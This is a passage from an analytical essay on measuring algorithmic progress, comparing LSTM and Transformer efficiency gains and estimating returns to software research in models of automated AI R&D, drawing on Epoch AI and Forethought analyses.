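with each growth rate in logarithms. A fit that has only the date to explain rising efficiency will count both parts as new discoveries.

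Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to separate the gain at fixed compute from the gain that depends on compute growth. From 2017 to 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. The doubling time is about 7 months in the first case and about 13 in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer itself, so progress measured from just after its introduction would be far slower. The Epoch AI review of software progress accepts that scaling up a few such changes may account for much of the measured gain, and says that earlier work mostly missed this.

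### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformer in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger than anything Gundlach and colleagues tested. The fit covers little more than a tenfold range of compute. Even the gain of 29 probably involves some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach that loss according to the published coefficients, several times more than the largest LSTM run should have used.

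At that distance, a small error in an exponent causes a large error in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Fixing A also changes the losses they had measured, so the narrower range is more sensible. That range still includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000, so the two estimates neither confirm nor contradict each other.

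The statistical error on the fitted exponents is at most 0.001. The main uncertainty is whether larger LSTMs would follow the same line. The widest LSTM has 384 units and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its vocabulary table must take up 384 × 50,257, or 19.3 million, of its 20.5 million parameters. That leaves only about 1.2 million for processing sequences. In a large LSTM, most of the parameters would process sequences, and the experiment doesn't show how that would affect the exponent.

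Better tuning might also help LSTMs, the older design, since few people have searched for good settings for large ones. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple optimizer, was much worse than newer ones for Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. On the other hand, the experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens, which may hide an advantage of Transformers on longer texts.

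Another group found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech modelling, and Sanderson and colleagues put the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ operations. The finding that the gain grows with scale is therefore fairly well supported, but the figure of 3,360 is much less certain.

### Finding a common reference point

Each field has its own equivalent of the problem size n. For linear programs it can be the number of rows, since very large models gained far more than the others between 1997 and 2001. For mixed-integer programs and SAT, difficulty is a better measure than size, because some formulas with a million variables are easy and some with a few hundred are very hard. In chess the equivalent is the thinking time or the level of play, and in machine learning it is the training budget or the target loss.

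These quantities have no common unit, but we can replace each with the amount of computation the old method needs. The exponent s then measures how quickly the gain grows with that amount.

| Comparison | Reference points | Gain | s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n³ steps against 100n² | n = 1 thousand and 1 million | 10 and 10,000 | 0.33 |
| Nearest-neighbour search | 100 and 100 million items | 15 and 4 million | 0.90 |
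| Stockfish 14 against 17 | Version 14 has 1 minute and 16 minutes per game | 6 and 16 | about 0.35 |
| LSTMs against Transformers | Fitted over the experiments | 7.9 at the highest loss compared | 0.28 |

The chess value comes from only two points, one of which the developers extrapolated, so its closeness to the value for Transformers may be chance. But the table shows that the problem also arises outside machine learning, so a chess factor from one-minute games needs a reference point, as a training factor does.

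Solvers are harder to add to the table because their running times depend partly on luck. If instances are sorted by the old solver's time, the slow group will include some on which it was merely unlucky, which exaggerates the new solver's gain there. Sorting by the slower of the two solvers' times treats both alike and avoids most of this bias, but it does not help with instances that the old solver never finished.

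A common unit makes it possible to compare fields at roughly the same amount of computation. Koch and colleagues stopped each solver after 24 hours. At 10 to 100 billion operations per second, one processor core performs about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations in that time, which is close to the smallest training runs in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison. At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 20-fold to 76-fold for language models from 2012 to 2023, depending on whether better data and tokens are included. This means a doubling every 21 to 31 months. The best mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 40 months on instances that both generations could solve. The 8-month doubling time usually used for language models in such comparisons comes from training runs that were mostly far larger.

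Much of machine learning's apparent lead over solvers may therefore come from its larger reference point. The comparison is rough, because computation is measured in operations for machine learning and in seconds for solvers, and most solver runs finished well before the limit. The same amount of computation is also not equally useful in both fields. A day of solver time can plan a factory's production, while a language model trained with 10¹⁶ operations can barely form a sentence.

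One could instead match the fields on normal use, taking the compute budget a serious user had at each date. Because those budgets grew over time, the measured gain would again include the growth in compute. The fields cannot be matched on performance, since a loss, an Elo rating and a proof of optimality have no common scale.

### Why algorithms and hardware advance together

Grace found that gains from algorithms and from hardware have been of similar size in several fields. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* describes this as puzzling, because huge companies develop hardware through tightly coordinated research, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy each other. It suggests that digital technologies may simply improve quickly, that better software tools may help both fields, or that better algorithms may help engineers design chips. It favours the explanation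 that there are always plenty of ideas for better algorithms, and faster computers let people test more of them.

The post later adds another possibility, that people already know algorithms with too much overhead for small machines. In the example at the start, the 100n² algorithm becomes worthwhile only above n = 100, where either algorithm takes a million steps. Users whose machines cannot perform a million steps in a reasonable time have no reason to adopt it. When they get faster machines and switch, a chart of the best available software shows algorithmic progress in that year, even if the algorithm is decades old. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a similar list: theoretical insights, insights that become usable only at scale, and experiments that need a lot of compute.

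The gain from some algorithms depends on the hardware available. In 2006, Go programs improved sharply with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by playing out many possible games. The method makes good use of extra processors, and by 2008 the developers of MoGo, a leading program, were running it on supercomputers. Linear-programming solvers like PDLP likewise became competitive once they could use GPUs.

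The Transformer fits less well. Extending Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines downwards suggests that LSTMs are better only below about 10¹³ operations, which one processor core performs in minutes. Hardware had passed that point long before 2017. But the gain at 10¹⁴ operations would have been only about twofold, which researchers could easily have put down to poor tuning of the LSTM. Forethought makes the related argument that if a method's advantage grows with compute, it is easier to notice in larger experiments, and that even a badly built Transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM.

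*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence against giving hardware most of the credit. It estimates how much compute developers used to create each of a set of innovations. Half of them would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. However, this count does not weight innovations by their gains. The original Transformer, the most valuable of them, took far less compute to train than GPT-2, so it could have been developed under such a cap, but most of its benefit would have appeared only in runs that the cap ruled out.

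Overcoming Bias also predicts that, if hardware drives algorithms, progress should slow for algorithms that run one step at a time but not for parallel ones, because the speed of single processors was growing more slowly by then while the number of processors working in parallel kept rising. Linear programming fits this prediction, since it made no significant progress in the decade after 2004 and recently moved to GPUs. Mixed-integer programming fits less well, because Bixby's series shows no slowdown between 2009 and 2017. Two problem types cannot settle the question, especially as mixed-integer solvers also began to use several cores.

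Part of the link between algorithms and hardware may come from how progress is measured. When researchers measure progress on problems that match the hardware of the day, an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with problem size shows a larger speedup each time the hardware improves. This effect cannot explain speedups on a fixed instance, such as Bixby's planning model. Thompson and colleagues attribute 49 to 94% of the progress in five fields to computing power, but note that this implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it. A fit like Ho and colleagues' can count some of the same kind of gain as algorithmic.

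## What mixed measures do to estimates of returns to software research

Some forecasters use records of past algorithmic progress to estimate what would happen if AI systems took over the research that improves AI software. Better software would let a company run more of these systems on the same chips, and they would improve the software further. But improvements get harder to find, and progress speeds up only if the extra research more than makes up for that. The evidence comes from chess engines, SAT and linear-programming solvers, image recognition and reinforcement learning.

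Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one researcher, which takes two months to write the two papers needed to double software efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, to 6 and then 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If it grows by a factor of 1.5, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. If it exactly doubles, every doubling takes two months.

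The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the example, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

### The growth equation

*Estimating Idea Production* takes its equation from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

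A is software efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant, so the left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent β (unrelated to the β of the scaling laws) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ describes how much more progress a larger effort brings at any one time, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. When A and I both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of A divided by that of I.

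Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the equation to a company whose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, c. Research effort is then I = cA, which gives

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β).

When r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the growth rate rises as A rises, whereas growth slows down when r is below 1. This holds only if A is runtime efficiency, because that determines how many AI researchers the chips can run.

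### Epoch's estimates

The best data come from Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues combined their efficiency series for the engine with the number of tests its volunteers ran each day, and estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1.

For each of the other four domains, they had just one average rate of progress, and they measured research effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject. They started from a very broad prior, with a median r of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 38, and updated it on that single rate.

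| Domain | What became more efficient | Doubling time used | Median r | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | Training compute | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Training data | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT | Runtime | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Runtime | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Epoch AI does not describe any of these results as significantly above 1, although the entire SAT interval is above 1. Epoch AI gives Stockfish the most weight and concludes that the data are not strong evidence for runaway progress from software alone.

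SAT has a much longer doubling time than vision but a much higher r, because its research community grew much more slowly. The published growth ratios imply that the number of SAT authors rose about 9% a year, while the number publishing on vision with deep learning rose almost 90%. Deep learning was a small field in 2012, so counting all vision researchers would probably have shown slower growth and given a higher r.

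The output side is just as uncertain. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time for SAT by combining a two-year Moore's law with Fichte and colleagues' statement that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. They did not calculate it from solver runs, and the pooled counts in Fichte and colleagues' experiment suggest four to five years.

Forethought also makes a rough estimate for algorithms in general. It divides Sherry and Thompson's median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees to get an r of 4. But the 28% applies to problems of size one billion, and smaller problems give a much lower r.

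The table divides growth in efficiency by growth in research effort, using the same research effort throughout each field. The calculation for mixed-integer programming is based on the assumption that the number of researchers grew as fast as in linear programming.

| Measure of software progress | Growth ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Linear programs, 9-fold speedup | 1.5 |
| Mixed-integer programs that both solver generations solved, 50-fold | 2.7 |
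| Mixed-integer programs with failures counted as 24 hours, 335-fold | 4.0 |
| SAT, doubling every 2 years | 4.2 |
| SAT, doubling every 4 to 5 years | 1.7–2.1 |
| Textbook algorithms, problem size 1 thousand | 0.9 |
| Textbook algorithms, problem size 1 million | 2.1 |
| Textbook algorithms, problem size 1 billion | 4.0 |

Even a correctly measured ratio can give a wrong estimate of r when growth has not been steady. For Stockfish, the ratio is 0.55/0.23, or 2.4, almost three times the value from the full fit. The other domains lack the detailed time series that could reveal such an error. If the ratio for vision were too high by the same factor, r would be about 0.5 instead of 1.4.

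The Stockfish estimate of r depends on how one converts Elo points into efficiency, because multiplying the logarithm of A by some factor multiplies r by the same factor. Epoch used self-play ratings and 99 points per doubling of compute. With 73 points per doubling, r rises to 1.1. With the smaller gains on the independent CCRL list, it falls to 0.5, and with both changes it is about 0.7. These figures assume that the differences measured between versions 3 and 13 hold for the whole record.

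Research effort also means something different for Stockfish, where the number of tests measures computing time spent on experiments rather than the work of programmers. A more efficient engine doesn't let the volunteers run more test games, because the games have fixed time limits, whereas in the automation model better software directly increases research effort.

### From training returns to runtime returns

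Epoch AI itself warns that the vision estimate measures training efficiency and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures sample efficiency, while the model requires runtime efficiency. Sample efficiency is further from runtime efficiency than training efficiency is. If a program learns a game from a tenth as many moves but does ten times as much computation on each, its sample efficiency rises tenfold while its training compute stays the same.

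The conversion exponent k shows how much this matters. If runtime efficiency is A_run = A_train^k, its growth rate is k times the growth rate of training efficiency. Substituting this into the growth equation gives

(1/A_run) × dA_run/dt = kθ × A_run^(−β/k) × I^λ.

The exponent β has become β/k and λ is unchanged, so

r_run = λ / (β/k) = k × r_train.

For example, suppose r_train is 1.4. Doubling the total research then makes training 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as efficient. If k is one half, the same research makes running the system only about 1.6 times as efficient, so the number of AI researchers grows by a smaller factor than the total research did.

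In Forethought's model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The next table applies this to the vision estimate at different values of k.

| k | r for runtime | 90% interval | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 18% shorter |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6–1.7 | About the same |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4–1.2 | 35% longer |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2–0.5 | About 6 times as long |

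If the first doubling takes a month, efficiency in the k = 1 row becomes infinite in less than six months, ignoring physical limits. In the k = 0.5 row, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Forethought points out that this would still be a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year.

If k is 0, reducing the compute needed for training can help only by freeing chips. A company that uses half its chips for training could at most double its number of AI researchers this way, even if training needed no compute at all.

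For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown's data gave a k of about 1.07, so r for runtime stays near 1.5. For recent language models, rough estimates of k ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. For runtime returns to exceed 1, the training r would have to be above 1.4 if k is 0.7, or above 5 if k is 0.2. Forethought mentions preliminary internal work at Epoch that put r for language models at least as high as for vision, but that doesn't settle whether their runtime returns exceed 1.

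The chess, SAT and linear-programming estimates need no such conversion because they already measure runtime. But none of these programs could do AI research. Forethought considers them less relevant than image recognition because solvers typically don't use deep learning, and neither do the chess algorithms Epoch analysed.

### Forethought's case for treating the two alike

Forethought distinguishes training efficiency from runtime efficiency but argues that the two have probably grown at similar rates. For language models, it starts with Ho and colleagues' estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 months. It considers this too slow because the estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run. For runtime efficiency, it uses an informal analysis of prices, which gives a doubling every 3.6 months. It considers this too fast because prices also reflect cheaper hardware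 and lower profit margins. It therefore uses a figure in between, about six months, for both.

Forethought explains its reasoning in the notes. Many improvements help training and running equally. A method that shrinks the model and its training data by the same factor helps training more, which is the case where k is one half. Other techniques affect only runtime, such as quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Forethought expects these cases to roughly balance, and cites the image-recognition record, where the two rates were almost equal.

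This balance is possible, but the runtime-only techniques would have to keep improving quickly. An 8-month doubling time for training is 1.5 doublings a year. If k is one half for the training methods, they add 0.75 doublings a year to runtime efficiency, and techniques such as quantization must supply the other 0.75. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 1 would give at most four doublings, enough for a little over five years. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs, can add more, but it moves some of the computation into training.

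Forethought also assumed that software explains most of the fall in prices. In their later price study, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues adjusted for markups and hardware. The share left for software was about 70% of the fall on the science test, measured in logarithms, and half on the mathematics test.

One can avoid k by comparing runtime progress directly with the growth of research. The growth ratio is above 1 if research effort grows more slowly than runtime efficiency, which rises 3.2-fold a year as the adjusted prices suggest, or 1.8-fold using the energy study. If language-model research grew as fast as Epoch's count of vision authors, the ratio would be 1.8 using prices and 0.9 using energy. That growth rate for research effort is a guess, and the Stockfish data show how far off a growth ratio can be, but this comparison measures output with the right kind of efficiency.

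*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools training and runtime efficiency into a single rate of 2.5-fold a year. For the same growth in research effort, this rate gives an r about a fifth lower than the runtime rate of 3.2-fold a year. Pooling can therefore bias r downwards as well as upwards.

### Better models instead of cheaper ones

A stronger part of Forethought's case is that a company can use more efficient training to build better models. Forethought says software has doubled once when an improvement raises AI research output as much as running twice as many copies would. By this definition, measuring runtime at a fixed level of performance misses much of the benefit.

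Suppose k is one half and a new method halves the training compute needed for a given quality. The company could train a model of the old quality and run 1.41 times as many copies, or it could spend its full training budget on a better model. If it increases parameters and data in proportion, the better model is as large as the old one, so the company can run the same number of copies, each more capable.

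With a training r of 1.4, progress accelerates only if each doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to having at least 1.64 (2^(1/1.4)) times as many researchers. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would therefore have to make each AI researcher as useful as about five earlier ones. That is plausible for problems that many weak researchers could not solve together, but Forethought does not measure it. A reader commenting on *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that new experiments would settle the wider debate and suggested studying what prevents AI from doing the research tasks, such as its need for data and its difficulty learning continually.

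Forethought thinks capability gains might double r, and that improvements after training might double it again. Its best guess for r is about 1 to 4. It warns that a company cannot use all of a training gain both to run models with less compute and to make them more capable. This also limits how far r can be adjusted. Treating the vision estimate of 1.4 as a runtime figure already assumes that the company uses the training gain to run models with less compute, so any further increase in r for capability has to come from other improvements.

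### Research on a fixed stock of chips

The historical estimates come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, but the model holds it constant, so Forethought lowers its range for r to about 0.5 to 2. Its later analysis of Gundlach and colleagues' results supports a cut of that size, since holding compute fixed halves the number of doublings in training efficiency between 2017 and 2025. But almost all of the remaining doublings came from the Transformer, so keeping half may be too high an estimate for a period without a comparable invention.

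Training efficiency matters directly for experiments, since much of AI research consists of training models to see what works. Suppose research effort grows as the square root of both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. If k is one half and cheaper training lets the company run proportionally more experiments, effort grows as A_train^0.75. A training r of 1.4 then gives 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05, just enough for progress to accelerate. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of compute however good the software is, effort grows only as A_train^0.25, which gives 1.4 × 0.25 = 0.35.

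Epoch AI considers the second case possible and warns that the simple model would then overstate the chance of runaway progress. Forethought expects ways around the limit, because past algorithmic improvements have reduced the compute that experiments need. But small-scale experiments may not show which methods work best at large scale.

Training time is another obstacle, because each new generation of AI researchers has to be trained before it can work. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a factor of 10 for a more capable model. The company would then have about 3.3 doublings to put towards better researchers, instead of the full 4.9.
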